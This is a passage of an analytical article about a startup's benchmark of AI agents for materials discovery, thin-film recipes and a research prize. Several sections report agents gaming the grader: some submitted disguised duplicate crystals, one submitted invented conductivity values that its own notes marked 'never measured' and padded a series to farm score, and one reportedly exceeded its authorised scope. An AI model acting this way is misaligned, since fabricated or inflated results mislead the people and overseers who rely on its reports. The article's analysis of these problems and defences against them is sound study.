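In three dimensions a model has many more blocks to choose from. There are seven ways to double a cell, 13 to triple it and 35 to quadruple it, which gives 55 ways to disguise one crystal, though symmetry makes some of them equivalent. Free software can undo all of them in a fraction of a second, so the gap in the checker was an ordinary programming oversight. The repeats also have the same density and energy per atom, so anyone who sorted the submissions by either number would have noticed them.

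Claude Opus 5 did this too, submitting one material 10 times in a run. A few such runs could distort the leaderboard. If one run in 20 contained 58 copies of a passing crystal and the grader counted them all, the model's average would rise by 57/20, or 2.85 materials per run, more than the gap between first and last place. Ten copies would add 0.45, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The company says its graded totals cover novel submissions, so it has presumably removed the repeats it knows about.

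Comparing primitive cells catches only exact copies. If a model shifts one atom in a doubled cell by a hundredth of an ångström, the two halves no longer match, and a strict program keeps the doubled cell. Allowing small differences solves this, but too loose a tolerance would also merge crystals that really do differ by small shifts of their atoms.

Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate the materials space*, replace the yes-or-no check with a distance to the nearest known crystal. They calculate it from measurements that don't depend on the choice of cell, such as the distances from each atom to its neighbours. In the chain above, every atom has neighbours at 2, 2, 4 and 4 Å, whichever block describes it. A shift of 0.01 Å changes those numbers by at most 0.01 Å, so the disguised crystal stays very close to the original. A benchmark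 could then require a minimum distance from everything already known or submitted. Someone would still have to choose that minimum, but the choice would be visible and the same for every model.

Duplicates have misled human researchers too. Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues (2025) found in *All That Structure Matches Does Not Glitter* that only about 40% of the structures in carbon-24, a widely used collection of carbon crystals, are unique. Scores on such a collection can be misleading even if no one tries to cheat.

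### Invented conductivities in the diamane series

In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivity values. It had been told to submit only "measured thermal conductivity values", meaning values calculated with the simulation tools, and warned that the grader would recompute the thermal properties.

The submissions in question involved diamane, a very thin sheet of diamond with hydrogen atoms bonded to its two faces. The thinnest version has two layers of carbon and the formula C₂H. Three layers give C₃H, four give C₄H, and so on. Each step adds about 0.2 nanometres of diamond while the hydrogen stays the same. Fable 5 kept a table of the series, which recorded where each conductivity came from:

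| Material | ε₀ | κ, W/(m·K) | Source of κ, according to the model | Status score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₂H, two layers | 4.47 | 684 | measured | 0.89 |
| C₃H, three layers | 4.83 | 660 | never measured | 0.83 |
| C₄H, four layers | 5.01 | 658 | measured | 0.80 |

The value for C₃H falls between those of its neighbours, so the model probably interpolated it. This was sensible and would have been acceptable as an estimate, but the instructions allowed only calculated values. The model had already labelled the value "never measured" in its own notes, and those notes were in the text it was working from, so a simple loss of memory is an unlikely explanation.

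The grader recomputed the invented numbers, so they could not have helped a bad crystal pass. C₃H would probably have passed anyway, with a conductivity more than 30 times the minimum. By inventing the numbers, the model skipped the most demanding calculation in the procedure and could submit more candidates in the same run. The harm could be greater in ordinary use. An agent reads its earlier notes when it decides what to try next, so a made-up value can misdirect hours of later work. A company that relies on the agent's numbers without recomputing them could spend weeks in the laboratory on the wrong crystal.

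The status scores in the table match 4 divided by the dielectric constant (4/4.47 is 0.89, 4/4.83 is 0.83 and 4/5.01 is 0.80), so Fable 5 seems to have been working towards a graded score with a target of 4, in addition to the published limit of 10. In message 302 of 638, it wrote that it would build C₈H because "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate". A score of 0.74 corresponds to a dielectric constant of about 5.4, roughly where the series should be by then. As the sheets get thicker, they approach ordinary diamond, which has a dielectric constant of 5.7 and would score 0.70, so the series could continue indefinitely without the score dropping much further.

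This is harder to prevent than the supercells. C₇H and C₈H have different formulas and different primitive cells, so strictly they are distinct crystals. But for a chipmaker they are practically the same idea, because both are thin sheets of diamond, one 1.4 nanometres thick and the other 1.6. Anyone able to grow one with the exact number of layers could probably grow the other. A minimum distance between submissions might catch the thicker sheets, since most of their atoms have the same surroundings as atoms in diamond. The benchmark could also count a family of related crystals as one find. Scientists who use AI to design polymers, which are long chains of repeated molecules, face a similar problem. When they restrict the length of the chain, the model may make small changes to the repeated unit instead.

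Physicists proposed diamane, the first member of the series, well before the benchmark existed, and laboratories have reported making single sheets of it or of close relatives. Fable 5's version is "bulk" diamane, which suggests many sheets stacked into a crystal. Weak forces would hold the sheets together, so heat should travel easily along them but poorly between them, as in hexagonal boron nitride. The κ of 684 is presumably the value along the sheets or an average over directions. The published pass mark doesn't specify a direction, but direction could determine whether the film is useful in a stacked chip.

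### Odd remarks in long runs

Discovered Materials found less reward hacking in OpenAI's models, but it says they became agitated, fatigued or confused during long runs. Midway through one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning included the sentence "I think I might need some relaxation time", followed by suggestions such as a calming walk and quiet reading.

The sentence is not good evidence that the model was tired. A language model learns from human writing to continue the text in front of it. After hours of failed calculations, its working text may well resemble the notes of someone having a bad day, who would naturally think of taking a break. OpenAI also gives developers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, so the summarizing process may have introduced some of the wording.

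Such remarks show that the model has drifted from its task. The usual remedy is to shorten the history. The harness stops the agent, saves the results and the list of failed attempts, and starts a fresh copy with only those notes. The company could test whether this helps by counting the finds in each half of a run, with and without a restart. If the second half yields far fewer finds, two four-hour runs would be better than one eight-hour run.

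### Why models do this

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Here the measure was the number of accepted submissions, and the purpose was a varied list of useful materials. For most of a run, a model raises its count by adding useful, varied materials. Once it has used up the obvious candidates, finding another good crystal might take an hour of calculations, while submitting another supercell takes a few seconds and raises the count without adding variety. "Cheating" is a convenient word for this behaviour, but it doesn't imply that the model understood its conduct as dishonest.

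Training is a likely explanation for the cheating. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a shortcut fooled the grader in some of those tasks, training strengthens the shortcut too. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that the company trained a model to seek reward to learn how badly it might behave without human intervention, and that the model behaved very badly. The experiment shows that training can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5 acquired its habits in the same way.

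Task difficulty also seems to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is only a rough parallel to the materials search, because it concerned unauthorised actions rather than invented data. But the drop suggests that developers can considerably reduce such behaviour, at least in the situations they test for.

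The same result is a reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's good record here. The founders say they have not had the problem with Sol, which they found much better behaved than the Claude models. Yet OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that Sol sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Sol may have had less reason to look for shortcuts in this benchmark because it was finding real candidates at a higher rate. Its shortcuts may also have been harder to notice. The supercells were easy to see once someone looked, and Fable 5 wrote "never measured" in its own table.

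### What the company did about it

The founders describe their approach as retroactive. They read the models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working through a problem), look for reward hacking and then fix the gap it exploited. They say they have found ways to prevent particular tricks, but new ones keep surprising them. The grader already had a defence for the conductivities, because it recomputed them whatever the model submitted.

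Recomputing is a much stronger check than reading traces. It works even if the model gives no sign of what it is doing, whereas reading works only if the model writes down something suspicious and the developer makes that text available. Reading is also slow. If a run uses 30 million tokens and only 1% of them are new text, a person still has 300,000 tokens to read, about as much as two or three novels. The company would probably need another language model to read them first, and that model would also make mistakes.

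A better way to prevent invented values would be for the harness to copy the conductivity directly from the simulation record, rather than have the model type it into its submission, and to reject any crystal that has no such record. Fable 5 could still have guessed the conductivity of C₃H for its own planning, which is a good use of a guess, but it could not have submitted the guess as a result.

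Another approach is to hide the full scoring rule from the model. One developer who runs AI agents in a long-running simulation told the founders that agents left alone long enough usually find the shortest route to whatever measure they can see. He asked whether the company had tried showing them something different from what it wanted. This is difficult in materials search because the agent needs the calculated properties to improve its next proposal. The company could show those properties but withhold the running score, and judge variety only at the end. Fable 5 would then not have seen that each extra layer of diamond earned it 0.74.

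Recipes are harder to protect against cheating because software can recompute a thermal conductivity but can't yet calculate whether a proposed method will grow the right film. The company therefore relies on its experts' rubrics. If a model learned to satisfy them without producing workable chemistry, the company might not notice until someone tried the recipe in a laboratory.

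## Writing a recipe and making a thin film

The benchmark also required models to write a recipe for growing each submitted crystal as a film. The models were much worse at writing recipes than at finding crystals, partly because of the way films grow.

### Sputtering, chemical vapour deposition and atomic layer deposition

Sputtering takes place in a vacuum chamber containing a little argon. A voltage strips electrons from some of the argon atoms, and the resulting ions hit a solid plate called the target hard enough to knock atoms out of it. These atoms cross the chamber and land on the wafer. To make aluminium nitride, engineers use an aluminium target and add nitrogen to the argon. The atoms arrive with several electronvolts (eV) of energy, far more than heat alone would give them, so aluminium nitride can crystallise on a wafer that is barely warm.

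Sputtered atoms travel in fairly straight lines, so they coat the sides of a deep, narrow trench poorly. Stray gas in the chamber can also contaminate the film. At a pressure of 10⁻⁸ torr, about a hundred-billionth of an atmosphere, enough gas strikes a surface each second to cover about 1% of it. A film growing at 0.1 nanometres a second adds about 0.4 of an atomic layer in that time. If the stray gas is water vapour and all of it sticks, the film could contain around 2% oxygen. About 1% oxygen can halve the thermal conductivity of aluminium nitride, so even a little stray gas can spoil a film made with the right recipe.

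In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases carry the elements to a hot wafer. The gas molecules, called precursors, stick to the surface and break apart, leaving the wanted atoms behind. For diamond, the gas is typically about 1% methane in hydrogen. The methane supplies the carbon. A plasma or a hot wire splits hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which remove graphite faster than they remove diamond. For aluminium nitride, the usual precursors are trimethylaluminium and ammonia, and the best crystals need more than 1,000 °C. On a cooler wafer, the precursors may break up only partly and leave carbon or hydrogen in the film. If the precursors react too readily, they form dust before reaching the wafer.

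Atomic layer deposition (ALD) uses similar precursors but keeps them apart. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) divides each cycle into a dose of precursor, a purge, a dose of a second reactant and another purge. In the best-known process, for aluminium oxide, trimethylaluminium reacts with the surface until there is nowhere left to attach, so growth stops by itself. Water then prepares the surface for the next dose. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nanometres, so a 100-nanometre film takes about 1,000 cycles, or nearly three hours at ten seconds a cycle.

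ALD usually runs at 100 to 300 °C and coats deep trenches evenly, which suits a chip with finished wiring. But its films are often amorphous and so conduct heat poorly. If the reactor is too hot, the precursor decomposes and growth no longer stops by itself. If it is too cold, the reactions don't finish.

### Why a stable crystal may be out of reach

Low energy doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a crystal. Wenhao Sun, a materials scientist then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, pointed out in a conference abstract that some compounds on the convex hull are very difficult to produce, while experimenters occasionally make less stable ones.

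Heat is often the obstacle. An atom that lands in the wrong place has to move before the next layer buries it. The number of hops it makes each second is roughly

r = ν × e^(−E/kT)

where ν is about 10¹³ per second, the rate at which the atom vibrates, E is the energy barrier to a hop, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With a barrier of 2 eV, an atom hops about 120,000 times a second at 1,000 °C but only once every minute and a half at 400 °C, roughly the most that finished wiring can stand. A film growing at 0.1 nanometres a second buries it within about three seconds. With a barrier of 1 eV, the atom would still hop more than 300,000 times a second at 400 °C.

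The benchmark's pass marks don't include this barrier, though it may determine whether a film crystallises at all. The strong bonds that make a crystal conduct heat well also tend to raise the barrier. The extra energy of sputtered atoms can partly make up for a cool wafer, but CVD and ALD supply less of this energy.

A competing structure can also form first. Titanium dioxide films grown at moderate temperatures often crystallise as anatase, although another form, rutile, is more stable. The ordered AlSiCN crystal discussed earlier would compete with a random mixture of its atoms and with separate grains of aluminium nitride and silicon carbide.

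The Molecular Foundry (2020), a research centre at Lawrence Berkeley, describes an attempt to make two oxides from a list of more than 225 predicted materials with a built-in electric polarisation. The researchers could not produce BiAlO₃, which other chemists had made as a powder under very high pressure. They grew the first films of BiInO₃, although several structures competed to form. These films were epitaxial, meaning that their atoms lined up with those of the crystal underneath. A chip's finished wiring provides no such template because its surface consists of patches of copper and glassy insulator.

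Some crystals lack a usable precursor, which has to evaporate, reach the wafer intact, react there and leave no residue. Sulfur sources are toxic, reactive and hard to control, according to USC Viterbi's *A New Method to Grow Materials for the Chips of the Future* (2024), which describes a safer technique from the university's engineers. Tellurium was also difficult to turn into high-quality films, but Shaastra's *Ultra-thin, ultra-cool* (2026) reports that scientists from South Korea, India and the United States have now developed a low-temperature ALD method for it. Researchers can sometimes find a way to deposit a difficult material, but doing so may take a research project of its own.

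### How the models' recipes fared

Specialists in thin-film deposition, from PhDs to professors, wrote the rubrics for the company's recipe test. A language model compared each recipe with the rubrics and chose one of three verdicts. A recipe could be critically flawed, so that a reviewer would not attempt it, possible to try but unlikely to work, or plausible enough to attempt. Discovered Materials published these results:

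| Model | Critically flawed | Possible but unlikely to work | Plausible | Novel submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 (81%) | 14 | 1 | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 (88%) | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (96%) | 10 | 0 | 222 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 43 |

(The verdicts for Fable 5 and Opus 5 add up to 163 and 224, slightly more than their submissions. The company may have graded a few recipes twice.)

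The most common fault in the rejected recipes was that they had no reasonable way to form the desired phase, the particular arrangement of atoms the model had designed. Fable 5's diamane series would probably run into this problem. A CVD reactor fed with methane and hydrogen can grow diamond, but the ordinary process has no step that stops the growth at exactly eight layers of carbon and caps both sides with hydrogen before the next sheet starts. The company also says that Opus 5 and Kimi K3 often wrote recipes that were critically flawed or dangerous to try. Some common precursors catch fire in air, so a mistake in a recipe could hurt someone.

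GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in this test is better supported by the 15 of its recipes that avoided the worst verdict, compared with none of Kimi K3's, than by its single success. Sol made 80 of the 505 submissions, so it would have had about a 16% chance of producing the only plausible recipe if the four models were equally likely to write one. Even the comparison with Kimi K3 is less certain than it appears from the counts, because a model can reuse a recipe. Fable 5 wrote during its diamane run that it had "a proven recipe template" for each new member of the series. If the template was bad, one mistake could account for many of the 143 failures.

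The verdicts also don't show whether a model wrote a poor recipe for a crystal that a specialist could grow or chose a crystal that nobody could grow. Sun separates the problem into whether a compound can exist in the laboratory, which method suits it and which conditions give a pure sample. The company could begin to distinguish poor recipes from poor choices of crystal by asking its experts to write recipes for 20 of the rejected crystals. If the experts also failed, better recipe writing would not help much, and the agents would need to consider whether a crystal can be grown before choosing it.

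No program can check whether a recipe will work, so a model has to rely mostly on what it has read. It also cannot copy a published recipe for the same film, because the benchmark rewards only crystals that nobody has grown as films.

### How far to trust the grader

The company says its experts reviewed and calibrated the grader, and that the grader's verdicts correlate with theirs. It has not published how often they agree, so "correlate" could mean anything from a loose tendency to near-perfect agreement. Still, using the grader is a sensible way to sort hundreds of recipes. The founders said on Hacker News, a technology forum, that conversations with specialists had been critical for catching recipes that fail silently, before anyone spends two weeks on them.

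The finding that most of the recipes are bad is fairly secure, because the grader rejected 465 of the 510 it marked and would have to be wrong very often for fewer than half to be bad. It is much less certain that exactly one is plausible. If one in twenty of the grader's rejections were wrong, another 23 recipes would be worth trying. If it approved only one bad recipe in 500, it would be expected to pass about one of these even if all of them were bad.

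Human experts could check the grader with modest effort. In a few days they could read all 45 recipes that didn't get the worst verdict, and then they could read a random sample of the rest. If they read 100 rejected recipes and found none worth trying, about 3% of the remaining 365, or 11 recipes, could still be good. The company could also add published recipes that are known to work, disguising the names of the materials where possible, and count how many the grader rejects.

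Agreement with experts would not settle the matter, because the experts are also guessing about crystals that nobody has grown. Yanguas-Gil recommends using model graders to mark questions that have a known answer and to extract numbers from long replies. For open questions about a deposition method, he suggests starting with human reviewers. In an earlier test called ALDBench, he and colleagues had seven experts score a model's answers to 70 questions about ALD. The answers tended to be less accurate when the questions were more specific, and a request for a new film's recipe is very specific.

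### Agents at the controls of an ALD reactor

Yanguas-Gil's review also covers tests of agents on the controls of a real ALD tool at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In some tasks, the model had to translate a direct instruction, such as to grow ten cycles using trimethylaluminium and water, into a command for the reactor. Nine models averaged 0.96 out of 1. In others, the request named only the film, such as ten cycles of alumina (aluminium oxide), and the model had to choose the chemicals from those connected to the reactor. The average fell to 0.82. GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-5 scored 0.93 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96.

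These scores are far better than the recipe verdicts, even though the models are older. The tasks were easier because somebody already knew a process for each film and the right chemicals were already attached to the reactor. The models did worse when a process was rare in the literature or its chemistry was counterintuitive, as when an oxidising gas helps to grow a pure metal. The literature has no process at all for a crystal that nobody has deposited, so the weaker recipe verdicts are reasonably consistent with these results.

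Another test asked an agent to find the shortest doses that still gave full growth in a simulated reactor. It covered five processes, with ten runs for each set of conditions. The agent nearly always reported success, and the growth per cycle was close to the maximum, but the dose times varied a great deal from run to run. A simple model of the surface suggests why:

G(t) = G_max × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

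Here G is the growth per cycle, t is the length of the dose and τ sets how quickly the surface fills up. If τ is 0.1 seconds, a dose of half a second gives 99.3% of the maximum growth and a full second gives 99.995%. The two results are hardly distinguishable in a noisy measurement, but the longer dose uses twice as much precursor. An agent that stops at either dose has made a good film, but the difference would matter in a factory.

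An agent may soon be more useful to Discovered Materials for tuning a process than for inventing one. A specialist could choose the chemistry, and the agent could plan the doses, read the measurements and adjust the next run. Newer models are probably better at both tuning and inventing, but a higher score on known processes would not show that they can invent new ones.

### Predicting whether a compound can be made

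Researchers can also try to predict whether a compound can be made before there is a recipe to judge. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) note that density functional theory is usually accurate at absolute zero but is a poor guide to which structures are plausible in practice. Their pipeline therefore centres the search on synthesizability, the likelihood that a laboratory can make a compound. In principle, an agent could use such a score alongside thermal conductivity and dielectric constant, and drop a crystal with a very low score before spending hours on its properties.

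Training and testing a predictor is difficult because scientists publish few of their failures. Yanguas-Gil describes a 2024 study by Kim, Jung and Schrier that tested language models on 393,053 compositions from two large databases. The researchers counted a composition as synthesizable if it also appeared in a database of known inorganic crystals, and 40,817 did, or about 10%. A predictor that labeled every composition unsynthesizable would therefore be right about 90% of the time without identifying a single compound that can be made. Many of the other 352,236 compositions may also be synthesizable, because the database omits compounds that nobody has tried to make as well as those that experimenters failed to make.

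The models in that study were given only the chemical formula, which does not distinguish diamond from graphite, or an ordered AlSiCN crystal from a random mixture. The study also counted a material as synthesizable if any method could make it, including firing a powder in a furnace at 1,500 °C, whereas Discovered Materials needs a film that forms below 400 °C. In the study's second test, models had to name precursors. The test covered 11,923 known reactions and 311 precursors, and drew on a collection of published recipes for inorganic materials. Most of these recipes start from solid powders, such as carbonates, so they are little help in choosing a gas for CVD.

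For chip materials, a more useful dataset would record both successful and failed attempts to grow films, with the method, the temperature, the surface the film was grown on and the phase that formed. The company could build one from its own experiments, though slowly. Failed attempts can be useful if they are properly recorded. At the Molecular Foundry, the failure to make BiAlO₃ helped researchers refine their predictions of stability.

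### The one plausible recipe

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the only recipe that the grader considered worth attempting. The company didn't give the material's formula or deposition method when it reported the verdict, although the material should be among the roughly 500 the company released for study. In August the company said it was making a "best effort attempt" to grow the film. EconoTimes wrote on 20 October 2026 that the company had reported no success and had set no date for its next milestone.

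Ten weeks without a result is only weak evidence against the material. If each two-week attempt had a 20% chance of working, all five attempts would fail about a third of the time. The company may also have started late, or may be checking a sample before announcing it. Martynenko (2026), in *HPCWire covers Mat3ra AlphaFilm*, says thin films normally take weeks or months to develop, and that article is about variants of aluminium nitride, which engineers already know how to grow.

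Making a film of the right composition would not be enough, because the atoms also have to be in the right places. The usual check is X-ray diffraction (XRD), in which evenly spaced planes of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles. The condition is

λ = 2 × d × sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between the planes and θ is the angle at which the X-rays meet them. With the common wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, a main reflection of aluminium nitride appears at 36.0 degrees (experimenters quote twice θ) and one from silicon carbide at about 35.6. Small grains blur these peaks. In a film with grains ten nanometres across, each peak is about 0.8 degrees wide, so the two would merge. An experimenter who hoped to have made ordered AlSiCN would have to look for much fainter reflections from the ordered pattern, or use an electron microscope.

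After that, someone has to measure the film's thermal conductivity. If the film has the correct structure but a κ of 4, the recipe worked but the material doesn't conduct heat well enough, at least at that thickness and quality.

### Two weeks in a borrowed laboratory

The founders say they do their experiments at partner laboratories at UC Berkeley and Stanford, which let them start quickly. They expect to need their own equipment for CVD, physical vapour deposition (which includes sputtering), XRD and Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a material from how it scatters laser light. They may build some of these tools themselves, because the models sometimes suggest changes that would allow a tool to deposit new materials. This could give the company an advantage, but when a film fails, the new machine would be another possible cause.

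A single run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, according to Discovered Materials, and a full attempt at a material takes about two weeks. If an attempt consists of ten runs at $300 each, trying all 45 recipes that did not receive the worst verdict would cost about $135,000, which the company could afford after its seed round. But one team trying them one at a time would need more than a year and a half, and trying all 505 novel submissions would take 19 years. The company has promised to make materials that models propose in future, so it will need either very selective graders or much faster experiments.

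Ten runs also cover few of the possible conditions. If a recipe has five settings with three sensible values each, ten runs cover about 4% of the 243 combinations. The settings can matter a great deal. R&D World describes an automated system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that grew tungsten diselenide films by vaporising a target with a laser. Over 125 learning steps, it found that raising the gas pressure from 45 to 107 millitorr greatly improved the films. A team that gave up after ten runs at the lower pressure might have blamed the material instead of the pressure.

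Varying the conditions within a single run can speed this up. In the project Martynenko describes, the National Laboratory of the Rockies sputters from several targets at once, so that composition and thickness change across one wafer. A scanning microscope then examines many spots automatically. The project has only recently begun, and aims to cut development from weeks or months to days or hours. The approach should suit materials whose proportions can vary smoothly. It is less obviously useful for a crystal that needs one exact composition, although it could show how close to that composition the film has to be.

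Better records could help with the poor repeatability that the founders describe. They tried fixed templates but decided that the most interesting observations, such as how viscous a liquid feels, are easier to describe at length to a language model. This seems like a good way to capture a researcher's hunches, but the company would do well to also keep automatic logs of temperature, pressure and gas flow, which people rarely remember accurately. The logs matter even more on shared university equipment, where residue from another group's work can end up in the next film.

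### The thermal interface materials

The company also claims to have made thermal interface materials as good as existing products. These are usually much easier to make than a new crystalline film on a chip, because they are typically polymers filled with heat-conducting particles. A small team can mix several versions in a day, press each one between two plates and measure the temperature difference.

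Its performance depends on more than thermal conductivity. The total resistance is

R = d / κ + R_contacts

where d is the thickness of the layer and R_contacts is the resistance where it touches the surfaces on either side. A layer 25 micrometres thick with a κ of 5 would add 7 degrees at the company's heat flux of 140 watts per square centimetre, before counting the contacts. A paste with twice the conductivity would be no better if it could only be spread twice as thick. It also has to keep working after thousands of cycles of heating and cooling, which can squeeze it out of the gap or dry it up.

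Fernholz reports that the company says it has matched materials chipmakers already use but cannot share the details. Such confidentiality is normal when a startup deals with possible customers, and the claim may well be true. But outsiders can't yet tell whether the company means conductivity on the first day or performance after a year in a server. An outside laboratory could answer most of these questions without revealing the ingredients by publishing the layer's thickness, the pressure on it, and its resistance before and after heat cycling.

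## Five unsolved problems and a $1 million prize

In early November 2026 Discovered Materials offered $200,000 for a solution to each of five old problems in materials science, or $1 million in all. Schock, whose AI-assisted German article summarises a TechCrunch report of 5 November, lists the five:

- a method that links a material's grains to its thermal properties, for designing better heat conductors
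- a numerical method for finding the structure of the boundary between silicon and silicon dioxide
- an improvement to density functional theory (DFT)
- an explanation of why light changes the behaviour of materials
- a theory of high-temperature superconductivity in cuprates, a family of copper oxides.

An advisory board of researchers from universities in several countries wrote the problems. Stanford professor Felipe Jornada is a member. The problems about grains, silicon and DFT are directly relevant to the company's search for insulators, while those about light and cuprates are mostly basic physics.

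### Grains and heat

If every boundary between a film's grains has the same resistance R and heat meets one every distance D, then roughly

1/κ_film = 1/κ_crystal + R/D.

Suppose a crystal has a κ of 300 W/(m·K) and forms a thick film of column-shaped grains, each 500 nanometres tall and 50 wide. With an R of 10⁻⁹ m²·K/W, close to the value for diamond, the film's κ is about 190 vertically but only 43 horizontally. This difference can't be calculated from an average grain size alone.

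In a real film, R also varies from one boundary to the next, and nobody has a general way to predict it. Describing how two grains meet takes five numbers, three for the rotation of one crystal relative to the other and two for the tilt of the boundary between them. Ten values of each would give 100,000 boundaries, though symmetry makes some equivalent. A new material would need a separate large simulation for each distinct boundary. Impurities also tend to collect at boundaries, and the arrangement of the grains depends on how the film grew.

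Discovered Materials could apply a solution to this problem sooner than a solution to any of the others. With it, the company could estimate how much of a candidate's conductivity would survive in a film and set a target for the grains before booking laboratory time. $200,000 would be a low price for the method if the winner had to hand it over, so a serious entrant would want to know who keeps the rights.

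### The boundary between silicon and its oxide

Nearly every transistor in a modern processor has a thin layer of silicon dioxide touching the silicon. The silicon is a crystal and the oxide is a glass, so the arrangement of atoms changes from regular to disordered within a few atomic layers. Experimenters know roughly how thick this transition is and what defects occur there, but not where all the atoms are. A common defect is a silicon atom with one unattached bond, which can trap charge and make the transistor less reliable.

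These defects are too rare for DFT to find by brute force. A good boundary has around 10¹⁰ of them per square centimetre, compared with 6.8 × 10¹⁴ silicon atoms in the top layer of the crystal. A typical DFT calculation might cover a patch two nanometres square, with about 27 of those atoms, so only one patch in 2,500 would contain a defect.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Growing the oxide takes minutes or hours, but a simulation that follows the atoms advances by only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) per step. An hour of growth would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps. Machine-learned potentials allow larger patches and longer runs, but those runs still fall far short of an hour. A winning method would need to reach the final structure without simulating the entire growth process atom by atom.

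Chipmakers have spent more than 60 years refining this boundary by experiment, so a solution might do little for ordinary silicon transistors. It could do more for silicon carbide, which carmakers use in the power electronics of electric cars. Silicon carbide's boundary with silicon dioxide has many more defects, which waste energy. A method that also worked for other pairs of materials would help Discovered Materials, whose films have to sit against silicon, copper or glass.

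### A better version of DFT

DFT is exact in principle. In 1964 the physicists Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density alone determines a material's lowest energy. Their proof implies that an exact formula exists for E_xc, the correction that DFT programs have to approximate, but nobody has a usable version.

A hydrogen atom, for example, has only one electron, which can't repel itself, yet the DFT term for average repulsion comes to 8.5 electronvolts (eV). The correction has to cancel all of it. One of the oldest approximations, which treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas, leaves about 0.6 eV uncancelled. That is fifteen times the 0.04 eV per atom that separates AlSiCN from its competitors.

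Much of this error cancels when a researcher compares two similar solids, because both calculations contain it. It cancels less well for band gaps and for materials whose electrons strongly repel one another. For example, the older approximations wrongly predict that the insulating compounds from which chemists make cuprate superconductors are metals.

A better approximation would improve every stage of a computer search for materials, including the machine-learned potentials. But physicists and chemists publish improved versions all the time, so a prize for "an improvement" needs a threshold. The judges could require an average error below 0.043 eV, a common target in chemistry, on molecules and solids that the entrants had not seen. They would also need to limit computing time, because a version 100 times as slow could produce excellent training data but could not check thousands of candidates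 a day.

### Light

Physicists understand many effects of light on materials well. A photon of visible light carries about 2 eV, roughly 80 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. That is enough to lift an electron across silicon's band gap, which is how a solar cell works.

The prize presumably concerns stranger cases. A short, intense laser pulse can turn some insulators into metals or alter a material's magnetism. In a few materials, it has produced brief signs of superconductivity at temperatures where they don't normally superconduct. Ordinary DFT finds a material's lowest-energy state, but a material just hit by such a pulse is far from that state. Its electrons can be thousands of degrees hotter than its atoms for about a trillionth of a second, so there is no single temperature to put into the usual formulas.

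*The path to room temperature superconductivity* discusses several "knobs" for controlling superconductors, including light, pressure and nanostructuring (shaping a material at very small scales). Researchers can predict only to a limited extent how each one will change a particular superconductor. A good theory might lead to switches that work in a trillionth of a second. Using them in chips is a distant prospect, because the lasers in these experiments use far more energy than a transistor does.

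### Cuprates

A superconductor carries current without resistance below a critical temperature. Physicists needed 46 years from the discovery of the effect to explain it, according to Project Syndicate's *A Hundred Years of Superconductivity*. The explanation, published in 1957 and called BCS after Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer, is that vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. In its simplest form, the critical temperature is

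T_c ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

where θ is the typical frequency of the vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly they bind the electrons. With a θ of 300 K and a λ of 0.3, T_c is about 12 K. Some cuprates superconduct above 130 K, and several of their other properties don't fit the theory either.

Most physicists suspect that the strong repulsion between electrons on the same copper atom is central. The simplest model of this repulsion is a grid of sites, each of which can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two. With four possibilities per site, N sites have 4^N arrangements. A patch of 16 sites has about 4.3 billion, which a computer can handle, but one of 36 sites has about 5 × 10²¹, too many to treat one by one. Approximate methods can handle larger patches, but they struggle to tell which state has the lowest energy, because a superconducting state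 and a competing one may differ by only a few thousandths of an electronvolt per site.

Solving this problem would matter more for energy than for chips. Project Syndicate notes that manufacturers already use cuprate wire in high-capacity power cables and in lighter generators for wind turbines. A theory might show whether a related material could work with much less cooling, but it would not produce that material by itself. BCS theory was 29 years old when experimenters found the first cuprate superconductor, and it had not led them to it. *The path to room temperature superconductivity* proposes shifting effort from calculating critical temperatures to predicting which compounds a laboratory can make.

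### The rules and the money

According to Schock, TechCrunch's report gave no deadline or conditions of entry. Sridhar considers it secondary whether a professor or an AI laboratory solves a problem, which suggests that people may enter without using AI. The advisory board may well judge the answers, since it wrote the questions, but Schock's account mentions no jury or definition of "solved". Jornada works at Stanford, where Ramdas trained and where the company does some of its experiments. An award would be more convincing if people without such connections approved it.

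The full $1 million would be a ninth of the company's $9 million seed round, a large sum for a startup that also wants to build a laboratory. The expected cost is much lower. If each problem had a 5% chance of an accepted solution within two years, it would be $50,000 for that period. Contest organisers can also insure against having to pay. It isn't clear whether Discovered Materials has done so or would use the investors' money.

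The prizes are unlikely to change what anyone works on. A physicist who explained the cuprates would be a strong candidate for a Nobel Prize, and $200,000 is trivial to a leading AI company. Sridhar says their purpose is to provide fixed reference points for AI in materials science, and he plans to judge from the submissions whether models are getting better.

### How the models did

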